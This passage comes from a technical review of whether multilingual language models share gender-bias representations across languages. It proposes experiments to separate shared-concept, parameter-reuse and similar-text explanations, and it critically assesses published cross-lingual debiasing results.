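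The number of late-layer neurons that two languages share can't show whether their biased answers have the same source. Suppose a model has the same middle-layer vector for "nurse" in English and Chinese but uses separate late-layer neurons to produce "she" and its Chinese equivalent. The overlap would be zero, even though both biased answers came from the same vector. The model could also use one late-layer neuron for female words in both languages, but learn separately from each language's text how strongly "nurse" activates it. The overlap would then be complete, although the stereotypes had separate origins.

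Low overlap in the last layers would make sense if those layers produce words in particular languages. To find out whether the association itself is shared, researchers would have to change the middle-layer vectors and measure how this affects biased answers in each language. If the association comes from the middle layers, switching off late neurons could stop a model from writing "she" after "the nurse said that" without moving "nurse" along the gender axis in the middle layers. A classifier that uses the middle-layer vectors could then still pick up the association.

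## Experiments that could separate the explanations

All four explanations predict much the same thing for a finished model trained on ordinary text. Their predictions differ for experiments that change the text, the training or the model's internal vectors. In the table below, "shared concepts" means the strict version of that explanation, in which a word and its translation have the same vector apart from the difference between their languages' mean vectors.

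| Test | Measure | Shared concepts | Parameter reuse | Similar text | Grammar, names or measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Reverse the gender–occupation links in one language's text | Axis | Stays shared | Stays shared | Becomes less shared | Stays shared, but only through names and gender endings |
| | Positions | Identical in both languages, between the two texts | Part, but less than the texts do | Part as far as the texts do | Part as far as the texts do |
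| 2. Rotate separately trained models into line | Axis | Matches worse than in one bilingual model | Matches worse than in one bilingual model | Matches as well as in one bilingual model | Matches only through names and gender endings |
| | Positions | Agree less than in one bilingual model | Agree less, mainly for languages with little text | Agree as well as in one bilingual model | No prediction |
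| 3. Follow checkpoints | Axis | Shared almost from the start | Separate at first, then merges | No prediction | Overlaps once the model has learned names and agreement |
| | Positions | Always move together | Converge as the axes merge | Agree once each language has enough text | No prediction |
| 4. Swap the attribute component between languages | Axis | Works as well as a swap within one language | Works best between languages with a lot of text | Works only after a rotation | Changes word endings, not answers about people |
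| | Positions | No effect, because translations have equal positions | Answers move towards the other language's stereotype | The same, but only after a rotation | No effect |
| 5. Use languages without grammatical gender, and age or class | Axis | Still shared | Still shared, less so with little text | No prediction | No longer shared |
| | Positions | Agree | Agree most where one language has little text | Agree where the societies do | No prediction |

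Shared concepts and parameter reuse give similar answers about the axis, since reuse may be how shared concepts arise. The positions separate them better.

### Test 1: reverse the stereotypes in one language

Researchers could train two bilingual models on three parts English to one part French. The first would train on ordinary French. In the second model's French text, female secretaries would become men and male engineers would become women, with every pronoun, article and adjective that refers to them changed to match. Mothers, brothers and people with no stated occupation would stay the same, so that "woman" and "man" keep their usual meanings. "Secretary" is a convenient test word because the French "secrétaire" has the same form for women and men.

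Suppose that ordinary text puts "secretary" at 1.5 on the gender axis in both languages, and that the reversed French text alone would put it at −1.5. The rough model used earlier for parameter reuse extends to both languages. Let n_E and n_F be the amounts of text, and let λ be the cost of storing two different positions. Training then picks the positions s_E and s_F that minimise

n_E(s_E − 1.5)² + n_F(s_F + 1.5)² + λ(s_E − s_F)²

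which leaves a gap between the languages of

s_E − s_F = 3 / (1 + λ(1/n_E + 1/n_F))

If λ is zero, each language follows its own text and the gap is 3. If λ is enormous, the gap vanishes and both languages settle at the weighted average. With n_E = 3 and n_F = 1, the results could look like this (the cosines are invented too):

| Result | Cosine between the axes | "Secretary" | "Secrétaire" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
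| Before the reversal | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Shared concepts (λ very large) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Parameter reuse (λ = 0.75) | 0.80 | 1.13 | −0.38 |
| Similar text (λ = 0) | 0.30 | 1.50 | −1.50 |
| Grammar or names | 0.80, or 0.10 without names and gender endings | 1.50 | −1.50 |
| Mixed (λ = 0.05) | 0.80, with or without names and gender endings | 1.45 | −1.36 |

The mixed result would support two explanations. The axes would still be shared across languages even though the texts express different stereotypes, so similar stereotypes couldn't be the reason they are shared, and parameter reuse would be the more likely cause. But positions along the axes would follow the texts almost completely, so the texts would explain the model's stereotypes in each language.

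The laboratory also rules out translations as the cause by editing all the French text, including text translated from English. If the French position still leans towards the English one, the influence must come through shared parameters.

A fall in the cosine would be harder to interpret, because any conflict between the two texts might push the axes apart. After the reversal, recognising that a sentence is French helps the model predict a secretary's gender. Blum and colleagues' tiny models kept their languages apart when the language helped prediction in this way, and did so more when it was easy to recognise. Writing one of the artificial languages in capitals was enough to make recall across languages worse. The laboratory could check for this effect by training a third model on French text that reverses something unrelated, such as which fruits are sweet. Better still, it could replace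 French with a disguised copy of English, like the Fake-English of K and colleagues, so that the two texts differ only in their stereotypes.

### What has come closest to test 1

*Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias* (Conti and Wisniewski, 2023) reports the experiment with the most control over the text. The researchers generated 10,000 French-like sentences from weighted grammar rules, which let them set how often each noun appeared with masculine or feminine articles and adjectives. They trained 20 small transformers per condition and used a probe to read a noun's gender from the last layer. When a noun had always had the same gender in training, the probe was right 99.26% of the time even in sentences that gave no clue to the gender, so the models had stored the gender with the word.

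Some nouns, like "artiste", can take either gender. When 75% of such a noun's gendered appearances were feminine, the probe classed it as feminine in 60.93% of sentences that gave no clue to its gender. Conti and Wisniewski conclude that the models don't amplify the imbalance. But the probe assigns one gender per sentence, so a slight but reliable feminine lean would produce 100%, not 75%. The result shows that the lean was weak compared with the noise, but gives little indication of its size.

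Their other result matters more for planning test 1. Reducing the share of feminine noun phrases from 50% to 10% had no clear effect on which gender the models favoured for nouns of unknown gender. Models trained on the same mixture differed widely, and some favoured one gender even after balanced training. A comparison of one normal and one reversed model could therefore show a large shift by chance. The study used a single language and deliberately left out meaning, so it could not test whether stereotypes spread between languages.

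In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took early checkpoints of OLMo 2, changed the pronouns in real documents that mention stereotyped professions, and repeated the next 500 steps of training for the 1B model and the next 150 for the 7B model. The models then showed a smaller accuracy gap between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it. A laboratory could similarly run a version of test 1 with less compute by continuing to train a bilingual model on reversed French. If the model's axes had already merged, this would show whether positions can separate on a shared axis, but not how the axis came to be shared. The editing would also have to be more precise, because Nadkarni and colleagues changed pronouns whether or not they referred to the worker. In test 1, that would change some pronouns referring to mothers to "he".

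Compute is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) pretrained small English models on about 100 million words in some 30 GPU-hours each, compared with more than 500 for BERT. They added a gender-flipped copy of every sentence with a gendered term, which clearly reduced bias, while duplicating random sentences reduced it only a little. They balanced the genders in the text rather than reversing them, and again worked in only one language.

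Even with a single language, models may not follow their training text as closely as the λ = 0 row assumes. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) reports that speech translation models do not consistently give each term the gender it most often has in their training data.

Two sets of controlled bilingual models appeared in 2026. Some of the 39 models in *Alignment without Transfer* are bilingual, pairing English with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. *Alignment without Transfer* varied the vocabulary, using tokenizers built for between 2 and 419 languages, but did not change the associations in the training text.

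In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models of 310 million parameters, some on English only and others on English plus one of eight languages. They then measured where 1,000 English concepts fall on 50 contrasts, such as red–white and mother–father. The positions differed more between a bilingual and an English-only model than between two English-only models with different random starts. This held when the bilingual and English-only models were trained on the same amount of English, and when their English documents did not overlap.

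If λ were zero, adding French would not change English positions, so this is some evidence for a positive λ. The evidence isn't strong, because each bilingual condition had only one training run. Nobody edited the second language's text either, so the shifts may not be towards that language's associations. The size of the effect also depends on the measure. On a score that compares each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, the excess over random variation averaged only 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.016.

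### Test 2: compare axes in separately trained models

Mukherjee and colleagues used 3,000 common words to align each pair of models by rotation before comparing them. But they measured each concept's position along its own model's axis, and rotation doesn't change those positions. The average difference was therefore 0.386 whether they fitted the rotation to the input vectors or to the contextual ones. Comparing the axes themselves does require a rotation.

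For test 2, a laboratory would train one model on English and another on French, fit a rotation Q on word pairs like "bread" and "pain", and compute the cosine between the rotated English gender axis, g_E Q, and the French gender axis, g_F. The word pairs would exclude family words, first names and occupations so that the fit does not itself align the gender axes. The laboratory would make the same measurement on two English models with different random starts, to find the highest value to expect, and on a bilingual model trained on the same English and French text, to see the effect of joint training. If the values were 0.95 for the English pair, 0.90 for the separate English and French models, and 0.90 for the bilingual model, similar text would be enough to determine how gender relates to other meanings. If the separate models reached only 0.50, with the other two values unchanged, joint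 training would be contributing to the alignment.

If gendered words are left out when fitting Q, the remaining words may hardly vary along the gender axis and so provide little information about where Q should send it. If they vary along every other dimension, only one direction is left for the axis, and Q maps it correctly up to a sign. If they leave ten dimensions empty, every rotation within those ten fits equally well. Researchers can measure this effect by repeating the procedure for other contrasts, such as by leaving out all temperature words and checking the hot–cold axis.

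Erasing gender from both models before fitting Q would ruin the test. If the English vectors have no component along g_E, the French vectors have none along g_F, and the words span all the other dimensions, the best rotation must map g_E to plus or minus g_F. The cosine between the mapped g_E and g_F would then be 1 or −1 for any two axes, related or not.

Zhou and colleagues showed that the basic procedure works. They used models of 125 million parameters, each trained on one language, and the non-English training text contained at most 0.1% English. A rotation fitted on translated sentences matched 88.7% of new sentences to their translations, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. They then transferred facts between models by replacing vectors. For example, while the German model completed "The capital of France is" in German, they replaced its vector for "France" with the English model's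 rotated vector for another country. Across five target languages, this made the other country's capital more probable in 66% to 85% of cases. Vectors from the target model itself did so in 76% to 98% of cases, and unrotated English vectors in fewer than half.

One would expect the last figure if similar text fixes the arrangement of the vectors but not their overall direction. However, a capital can become more probable without becoming the model's answer. The team also tested only facts, and fitted the rotation on ordinary sentences that presumably mention men and women. No one appears to have compared gender axes using a rotation fitted without gendered words.

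### Test 3: find out which comes first

At each checkpoint of a bilingual model, researchers would compute the cosine between the two gender axes and the positions of several hundred occupations in both languages. They would need many early checkpoints, because in Mukherjee and colleagues' models the second language had already shifted English positions at the first checkpoint, after roughly 17 million tokens. Körner and colleagues had 26 checkpoints for EuroLLM's 4 trillion tokens, an average of one per 150 billion.

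With ordinary text, the order alone proves little. If the axes merge at step 2,000 and the positions agree at step 5,000, the stereotypes may have spread along the shared axis, or each language may have needed 5,000 steps to learn its own stereotypes. Using the reversed French from test 1 would distinguish these possibilities. Under parameter reuse, "secrétaire" should move towards −1.5, then turn back towards the English position as the axes merge. If the languages share one concept from the beginning, the word should never have a position separate from the English one. If only the text matters, it should reach −1.5 and stay there.

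Researchers could also try to change when the axes merge by adding translated text to the training data. In Leino and Tiedemann's experiment, the model with the most translated text looked best aligned over the first 20,000 steps and the one with none looked worst, although the difference did not last. If adding translations makes the axes merge earlier and the positions then converge earlier too, the merger probably causes the convergence. The added translations would also need to contain the reversed stereotypes, because otherwise they would carry the English ones.

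Existing studies have tracked either alignment across languages or bias during training, but not both. Riemenschneider and Frank saw neurons merge across languages, and *Crosscoding Through Time* describes the same process for grammar in BLOOM. After 6 billion tokens, the model had a separate English feature for detecting main verbs, and by 55 billion many such features had merged with those of other languages. Körner and colleagues found shared concepts at every stage they tested, but measured only the translation of nouns. None of these studies measured stereotypes. The studies that tracked bias each covered a single language. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) followed gender through the training of a small English model of an older type, and Trhlik and colleagues saw bias rise early and level off while language ability was still improving.

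### Test 4: swap one component

An interchange intervention is activation patching with a definite prediction, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines it. If the part of the activation copied from one run into another encodes only gender, the model's answer should change exactly as it would if the person's gender had changed. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps that have the predicted effect.

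For an attribute axis g, the swap changes one coordinate. Let x be the vector for a word in French, y the vector for a word in English, and m_F and m_E the language means. The new French vector is

x′ = x + [(y − m_E) · g − (x − m_F) · g] g

This gives x the same position as y along g and leaves everything orthogonal to g unchanged. Without the language means, the swap could also transfer some of the difference between English and French.

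Researchers could test the axis and the positions with separate swaps. To test the axis, they would put the component from English "mother" into a French sentence about a father, see whether the model continues with "elle", and compare the effect with that of a swap between two French sentences. To test the positions, they would put the component from "secretary" into "secrétaire" and see whether French answers become as biased as English ones. The position test works best on models from test 1. In an ordinary model, both words may already be at 1.5, in which case the swap would do nothing under any explanation. In the reversed model with λ = 0.75, it would move "secrétaire" by 1.51, from slightly male to clearly female.

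A model may not encode a language's gender information along the direction researchers expect. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find directions along which swapping components between two activation vectors has the predicted effect. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the swap in three steps: rotate both vectors, exchange the chosen coordinates, and rotate back.

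*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* warns that such a search can find a direction the model doesn't use. Suppose the first number in a vector is 1 for women and −1 for men but never affects the answer, while the second number affects the answer but is always 0. A search could settle on the direction halfway between the two axes, (0.71, 0.71). Swapping a woman's component along this direction into a man's vector turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the answer changes, even though that number never encoded gender. The difference between the female and male means avoids the problem here because it gives the direction (1, 0), and swapping along that direction correctly has no effect.

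The closest experiment on gender switches components off instead of swapping them. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that translate sentences such as "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room". It identified the attention heads, the separate units within an attention step, that draw most on "he" or "she" when the model writes the article for "housekeeper". Switching off up to 20 of these heads disrupted feminine articles in Italian, Spanish and French but left masculine ones mostly intact. This fits a default to the masculine, which one of the models chose about 90% of the time when there was no gendered pronoun.

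Many of the same attention heads were important for every target language. But the input was always English, so these heads may only process English pronouns. The experiment would need French or Italian input to show that languages share them. It also tests how a model uses an explicit pronoun, which can override a stereotype, rather than where the model places "housekeeper" in the bias subspace when there is no pronoun.

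*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* uses distributed alignment search in several languages, but only for syntax. For gender, *GKnow* (2026) has suitable English prompts that separate words gendered by definition, such as "monk" and "nun", from stereotypes. A laboratory could translate these prompts, with some care. When Körner and colleagues had native speakers check the results of concept swaps, some apparent improvements were changes of meaning, such as French "avocat" switching from "avocado" to "attorney". French "femme" means both "woman" and "wife", so a swap meant to change gender could also change marital status.

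### Test 5: remove grammatical gender

The last test repeats the others with different languages and attributes. Finnish and Turkish have no grammatical gender and use one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a gender axis in either has to come from words like "mother" and "man". If the cosine between gender axes were 0.80 for French and Spanish but 0.30 for Finnish and Turkish, either grammar or the amount of training text could explain the gap. An age axis can separate these explanations, since none of the four languages marks age in its grammar. If the age cosine were also much lower for Finnish and Turkish, the model would probably just represent those languages less well. If it were 0.80 for both pairs, grammar would be the better explanation.

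As with names, a probe for age could transfer between languages by recognising surface forms, because "25" and "75" look the same in all four. Writing the numbers out or using words such as "pensioner" would remove this cue. Class is more useful for testing where occupations fall along the axis than for testing the axis itself, because societies differ in which occupations they regard as prestigious. For those occupations, the similar-text explanation predicts different positions across languages, while the explanation based on strictly shared concepts predicts the same positions.

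No study has fully carried out this test. Choi and colleagues included Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which lack grammatical gender, and found that Claude rated women higher than men on all 16 emotionality items in Korean. But they measured only the answers and did not examine the axes. Tumurchuluun and colleagues covered age and class and removed internal features, but did not compare the directions of the axes. Conti and Wisniewski left languages without grammatical gender to future work. The training set-up of Mukherjee and colleagues would suit the test well, since their eight added languages include Chinese, Persian and Indonesian.

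### Evidence that fits every explanation

A high cosine between two languages' gender axes is the most common evidence for a shared representation, but each explanation can account for it. In the worked example, the cosine before the reversal is 0.80 whichever explanation is true.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a broader similarity score, can't show that two languages use the same axis. It compares the pattern of similarities within two sets of vectors and ignores any rotation between them, so it would be just as high if the axes were at right angles. A high CKA doesn't require joint training either. Zhou and colleagues found an average CKA of 0.78 for translated sentences in models that shared no parameters, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences.

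Similar benchmark scores are even weaker evidence. If a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 60 of 100 pairs in both English and French, the two sets of 60 may have all their pairs in common or as few as 20. Nie and colleagues' comparison of multilingual and single-language models has this limitation. Even if the model's preferences matched on every pair, they could come from two separate sets of neurons trained on similar text.

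Two-dimensional plots usually show the two directions along which the vectors vary most. These may mostly reflect language and topic, while gender accounts for perhaps 1% of the variation and doesn't show up. Two languages can therefore form separate clusters but share a gender axis, or overlap completely but have gender axes at right angles. In Zhou and colleagues' plot, English and French sentences form a single cloud after rotation, although the vectors come from two separately trained models.

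## Removing bias from several languages at once

Any method for removing bias in several languages makes an assumption about what the languages share. If the strict version of shared concepts is right, an erasure fitted in English should work everywhere. If the overlap comes from similar text, engineers would have to map the languages onto one another first. If languages share parameters only partly, an English erasure should help somewhat in other languages, and adding data from those languages should help more. The results are evidence about why languages share an attribute axis, but they show little about where stereotyped words fall on it, because a complete erasure puts "nurse" at zero whether it started at 1.5 or 0.2.

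### English debiasing in multilingual BERT

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad comparison in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*. They applied five debiasing methods to multilingual BERT in English, French, German or Dutch and tested each version in all four languages. For each of gender, race and religion, the tests used three samples of 40 sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs. The score is the distance from 50%, which indicates no bias.

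SentenceDebias did best, reducing the distance by 13%, from 11.1 points to 9.6, averaged over all combinations of languages. That is a net change of about five sentence pairs out of 360 in each language.

Chance also keeps these scores above zero, because the team appears to average the distances from 50% across separate 40-pair samples. A model that chose at random would be 6.3 points from 50% on average. Multilingual BERT scored 6.1 in English before any debiasing, so it had little measurable bias to remove, and all five methods fitted in English made its score worse. Reusens and colleagues say the methods overcompensate, pushing the model past 50% towards the less stereotyped sentences, but random changes to the model's choices would look much the same.

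The gender results are more informative. SentenceDebias with an English direction lowered the share of stereotyped choices in German from 60.9% to 51.7%, almost as far as a German direction did (50.0%). In Dutch, the English direction lowered it from 56.3% to 49.6%, and the Dutch direction lowered it to 47.1%. Each change involves only 8 to 13 pairs, but one would expect these results if the three languages largely share a gender axis. They are compatible with the failed erasures of Gonen and colleagues, who trained a new probe after each erasure, whereas here the model's own output layer stayed the same.

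For religion, erasing a direction had little effect even when the direction came from the language being tested. The Dutch score fell only from 80.8% to 76.7% with a Dutch direction, so the religion tests can't show whether erasures transfer between languages.

### How IMSAE works

Shao and colleagues designed Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure (IMSAE) for languages whose axes only partly coincide. It extends their single-language method, SAL, by fitting a series of erasures to different groups of languages:

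1. Choose a sequence of groups. In the main experiments, all the languages together come first, followed by each language alone.
2. For the first group, compute Ω = Σ x zᵀ over all its texts, where x is a text's vector and z its label. This is the same kind of cross-covariance matrix that SAL uses.
3. Multiply Ω by P, the combined effect of all erasures so far. At the start, P changes nothing.
4. Take the singular value decomposition of the result and drop the directions with the largest singular values. If the columns of U are the remaining directions, replace P with UUᵀP.
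5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next group.

A small example with invented numbers shows why one erasure isn't enough. Languages A and B each have as many texts about women as about men, and we have subtracted each language's mean. If we label the texts about women 1 and those about men −1, Ω points along the difference between the female and male means, so each round removes one direction.

| Stage | Gender difference in A | Gender difference in B |
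| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (4, 2, 0) | (4, −2, 0) |
| After erasing the direction for A and B together, (1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, −2, 0) |
| After erasing A's remaining direction, (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

After the first round, the average female and male vectors are equal in the pooled data, but a probe trained on either language alone can still predict gender from the second number. The next round removes the remaining gender information in A and, in this case, also in B.

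IMSAE can also work in a language that contributed no data if, as Shao and colleagues assume, the average vectors of every language are weighted mixes of a few common components, fewer than the number of languages. In the example, the components could be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If a third language had a gender difference of (3, 1, 0), IMSAE would remove all of it. If the difference were (3, 1, 2), (0, 0, 2) would remain, because neither A nor B uses the third number. A strictly shared concept has a single component, so any one language would be enough to find the axis. If there were as many components as languages, data from one language could not replace data from another.

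The printed formula for IMSAE doesn't subtract each language's mean. Unless the team centred the data beforehand, IMSAE may remove part of that mean along with gender when a sample contains far more men than women.

### Gender erasure with and without the target language

Shao and colleagues tested IMSAE on biographies in English, French and German. They erased gender from each model's last-layer vectors, trained a classifier to predict professions from the result, and measured the true-positive-rate gap between women and men. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the gaps in percentage points were:

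| Biographies in | Before | Erasure from the same language | From all three languages | From the other two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 13.7 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| French | 25.0 | 19.3 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| German | 26.8 | 21.6 | 22.2 | 27.2 |

The German gap shrinks when the erasure includes German data and grows slightly when it doesn't. Adding English and French to the German data doesn't shrink it further. Across the eight models and three languages tested, the average reduction was 1.7 points with data from the same language, 1.6 with data from all three, and 0.6 with data from only the other two. In Shao and colleagues' table, additional languages reduce bias further in only one of the three main models, multilingual BERT, although they write that this happens in two.

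This counts against strictly shared concepts, because English and French should then have been enough. It also suggests that those two languages lack some components of the German gender difference. Partial sharing through reused parameters fits better, as does similar text across the languages, which would produce matching axes only after a rotation.

However, the gap only indirectly measures whether an erasure worked. In multilingual BERT, the German gap fell by 4.5 points after an English erasure but by only 0.3 after a German one, although the German erasure should have removed more of the gender information in German. Erasing gender across a whole dataset can leave differences within single professions, and the gap depends on those differences. Training a new gender probe on German after each erasure would test more directly whether the languages share a gender subspace.

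### Other attributes and the cost in accuracy

On biographies, erasure reduces LLaMA's accuracy at predicting professions only slightly, by about two points in English and by half a point or less in French and German.

Erasure lowers accuracy far more when the attribute is closely tied to the task. Shao and colleagues collected programming questions and answers from the English, Portuguese and Russian sites of Stack Exchange. The task was to predict whether a post was helpful, which they defined as having four or more upvotes rather than none. They erased the author's reputation, which on these sites comes largely from upvotes. In multilingual BERT, erasure with all three languages reduced the Portuguese gap between high- and low-reputation authors from 16.2 points to 0.6, but accuracy dropped from 78.3% to 58.5%.

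The gap is smaller partly because accuracy is lower. A classifier that guesses at random recognises helpful posts equally often for both groups of authors, so its gap is zero. Erasure also can't separate the unfair use of reputation from the legitimate information that a well-regarded author tends to write useful answers.

Russian barely benefited from the other languages' data. In multilingual BERT, its gap fell from 18.0 to 17.9 points without Russian data and to 3.3 with it. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the gap fell from 16.4 to 16.1 without Russian data and to 5.8 with it. Shao and colleagues suggest that the Cyrillic script, case system and word order may be responsible. Script alone seems an unlikely cause, given how little transfer declined in the "Fake-English" experiments of K and colleagues.

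Portuguese appears to show the opposite. Without Portuguese data, IMSAE still reduced the Portuguese gap in multilingual BERT to 1.7 points. Erasing only the English direction left the gap at 16.1, and erasing only the Russian direction left it at 16.2. If the Portuguese direction is at right angles to both, it is also at right angles to every combination of them, so erasing them together shouldn't help. In all eight models, the accuracy loss from IMSAE without Portuguese data is also within 0.3 points of the loss from a Portuguese-only erasure. An error such as accidentally including Portuguese data would explain these results better than transfer does.

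The team also erased gender, race, age and country from vectors of tweets in five languages before training a hate-speech classifier. In multilingual BERT, using all the languages for the erasure reduced the Polish gender gap from 11.6 points to zero with almost no loss of accuracy, but increased the Portuguese race gap from 1.0 to 12.3 points. The Portuguese test set for race has only 163 tweets, and the gap compares two groups among the hateful ones, so a few tweets can change it a lot.

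### Aligning the languages before erasing

Peng and colleagues assume that languages are too poorly aligned in the model's own vectors for an English direction to work in other languages. They therefore map the vectors into a new space, erase the attribute there, and map them back.

The mapping is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. One encoder, shared by all languages, turns a vector from the last layer of Aya-expanse-8B into 128 numbers. A separate decoder for each language turns those numbers back into a vector of the original size. The training data were 152,938 sentences from TED talks, each in English, French, German and Dutch. For a pair of translations with vectors x and y, training minimises the sum of four errors:

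- reconstructing x from x;
- reconstructing y from y;
- reconstructing y from x;
- reconstructing x from y.

The German decoder has to produce the same vector whether the 128 numbers came from the German sentence or its English translation. The encoder can make this possible most easily by giving both sentences nearly the same 128 numbers. In two-dimensional plots, the original vectors form four separate clusters, one for each language, and these clusters merge after encoding.

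The team then fitted INLP and SentenceDebias in English, both in the original space and in the new one. The scores are again distances from 50% on CrowS-Pairs, averaged over gender, race and religion:

| Test language | Before | INLP, original space | INLP, new space | SentenceDebias, original space | SentenceDebias, new space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 14.2 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
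| French | 16.9 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| German | 11.4 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 7.8 |

An erasure based on English does not reduce the measured bias in Dutch in the original space, but it removes almost two thirds of it after alignment. Taken at face value, this strongly supports the idea that languages arrange gender and other attributes similarly but along imperfectly matched axes.

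But better alignment can't be the whole explanation, because the English score also improves much more in the new space, and an English direction needs no alignment to work in English. The autoencoder itself may be reducing the scores. It keeps only 128 numbers and was trained on averages over whole sentences, whereas the model computes word probabilities from the vectors of single tokens. If the autoencoder loses the details that make one sentence of a pair more probable than the other, the model's choices will become more random and its score will move towards 50%.

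The test sets make this hard to rule out. They are the same 40-pair samples that Reusens and colleagues used, and a model choosing at random would score between 3.6 and 6.3, depending on how the samples are averaged. The Dutch score of 5.8 is in that range. Peng and colleagues report no run in which they encoded and decoded the vectors without erasing anything, which would separate the two effects. They found that debiasing in the new space changed results on three English language tasks by at most 1.3%, so the vectors keep much of their meaning. However, judging whether a film review is positive takes less detail than choosing between two nearly identical sentences.

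The four languages are also closely related and have plenty of text on the web. An autoencoder for Thai or Swahili would have fewer translated sentences to learn from and probably more misalignment to correct. Nadeem and colleagues found that steering with aligned vectors reduced political leanings more consistently across languages than steering with separate vectors for each language, which worked unevenly in Asian languages with little text.

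### Thai and Indonesian

*Bias Beyond English* tests English debiasing on more distant languages. It uses XLM-R and a machine-translated version of CrowS-Pairs, and compares SentenceDebias with two methods that train the model further on English Wikipedia. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of sentences with words such as "businessman" and "businesswoman" swapped, while dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The reductions in the bias score, in percent, were:

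| Test language | SentenceDebias | Counterfactual augmentation | Dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 22.4 | 12.7 | 9.6 |
| Chinese | 38.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Russian | 23.9 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Thai | 34.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Indonesian | 22.9 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The paper interprets the SentenceDebias results as a sign that these languages share a bias subspace, and calls for research into why. Shared concepts would explain good transfer to Thai, but not why an English direction would work better in Thai and Chinese than in English. The results of the two training methods are more plausible. Their effect is largest in English and smaller in every other language, as one would expect if the languages partly share parameters.

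The scoring formula may explain the surprising result. It divides the average difference in log probability between the two sentences of a pair by the average size of the log probabilities. Suppose a model gives two sentences log probabilities of −20 and −24. The difference is 4 and the average size is 22, so the score is 0.18. If an edit makes the model worse at predicting ordinary words and lowers both log probabilities by 6, the difference is still 4, but the measured bias falls by 21%, to 0.14, even though the model's preference hasn't changed.

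The score also does not depend on which sentence the model prefers, so it would fall just as much if an edit weakened preferences for the less stereotyped sentences. The paper reports no control that removes a random direction from the same layer, which would show how much of the reduction is related to social groups. The Thai and Indonesian figures are therefore weak evidence for a shared subspace.

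### Training on several languages

Some engineers change the model's weights instead of erasing a direction. In *Multiple-Debias*, Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained multilingual BERT and XLM-R on Wikipedia text in five languages, in which gendered, racial and religious terms had been swapped. They combined this with self-debiasing, which makes a model less likely to choose words that become more probable when it is told that discriminatory text follows.

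On translated gender pairs from CrowS-Pairs, multilingual BERT's scores in German, Chinese, Spanish and Japanese were on average 4.7 points away from 50%. The combined method reduced this distance to between 2.2 and 3.9 points, depending on the training setup, while swapping terms in a single language increased it to 10.0, mostly because of Spanish. This suggests that using text from several languages helps. But in XLM-R, the distance was lower after swapping terms in one language (3.2 points) than in several (4.7). Each result comes from one training run, so the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

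### Whether erasure changes what a model writes

None of the erasure experiments had a model generate text. IMSAE changes vectors that go to a separate classifier, so the model's own text stays the same. The CrowS-Pairs experiments change the model's probabilities but measure them only on fixed sentences that the model might never produce.

In principle, erasing an axis from the last layer has a direct effect on the next word. With u_t again the output vector of a word t, removing the axis g changes the word's score from x · u_t to

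x · u_t − (x · g)(g · u_t)

Suppose each unit along g adds 0.5 to the score of "she" relative to "he", and no other direction affects the choice. If "the nurse said that" puts x at 1.5, "she" is e^0.75, or about 2.1, times as likely as "he". If "my mother said that" puts x at 4, "she" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. After the erasure, the two pronouns are equally likely in both sentences. Like switching off a neuron for female words, the erasure removes both the stereotype and the information that mothers are women. In a real model, other directions would preserve some of that information, and probably some of the stereotype.

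Thoroughly erasing the axis would probably make text in every language worse, even if the languages shared it perfectly. Moving only "nurse" would require knowing the stereotype positions in each language, which a shared axis doesn't provide.

The closest test of whether a model's answers change comes from training. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained Aya-Expanse-8B in one language to choose "Unknown" instead of stereotyped answers about nationalities, then tested it in ten languages. Training in English reduced stereotyped answers in all ten. When the team instead trained the model to forget facts about invented authors, it forgot them mostly in the training language.

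The two experiments trained the model differently, so their results don't show that languages share stereotypes more than facts. Only the stereotype experiment rewarded a particular alternative answer, and a model can learn to pick "Unknown" in any language without changing what it associates with a nationality. Farashah and colleagues found that without an extra penalty for departing from the original model, the trained model also gave neutral answers to unrelated questions. Asking the model to write stories about people of different nationalities, where it can't choose "Unknown", would show whether its associations had changed too.

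## What closer alignment between languages would do to bias

Erasing a gender axis fitted on English often has little effect in other languages because their gender axes only partly match the English one. Many engineers already train multilingual models to give translations more similar vectors, so that skills learned in English work in other languages. This should also help corrections made in English reach those languages, but it could spread English stereotypes to them too.

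The rough model of parameter reuse shows both effects. It put "nurse" in language B at (0.2n + 1.5λ)/(n + λ), where n is the amount of text in B, λ is the cost of storing a separate position, and 1.5 is the English position. Alignment training in effect raises λ. Suppose n is nine times λ, and alignment makes λ ten times larger:

| Position of "nurse" in B | Before alignment | After alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
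| English left at 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| English first corrected to 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

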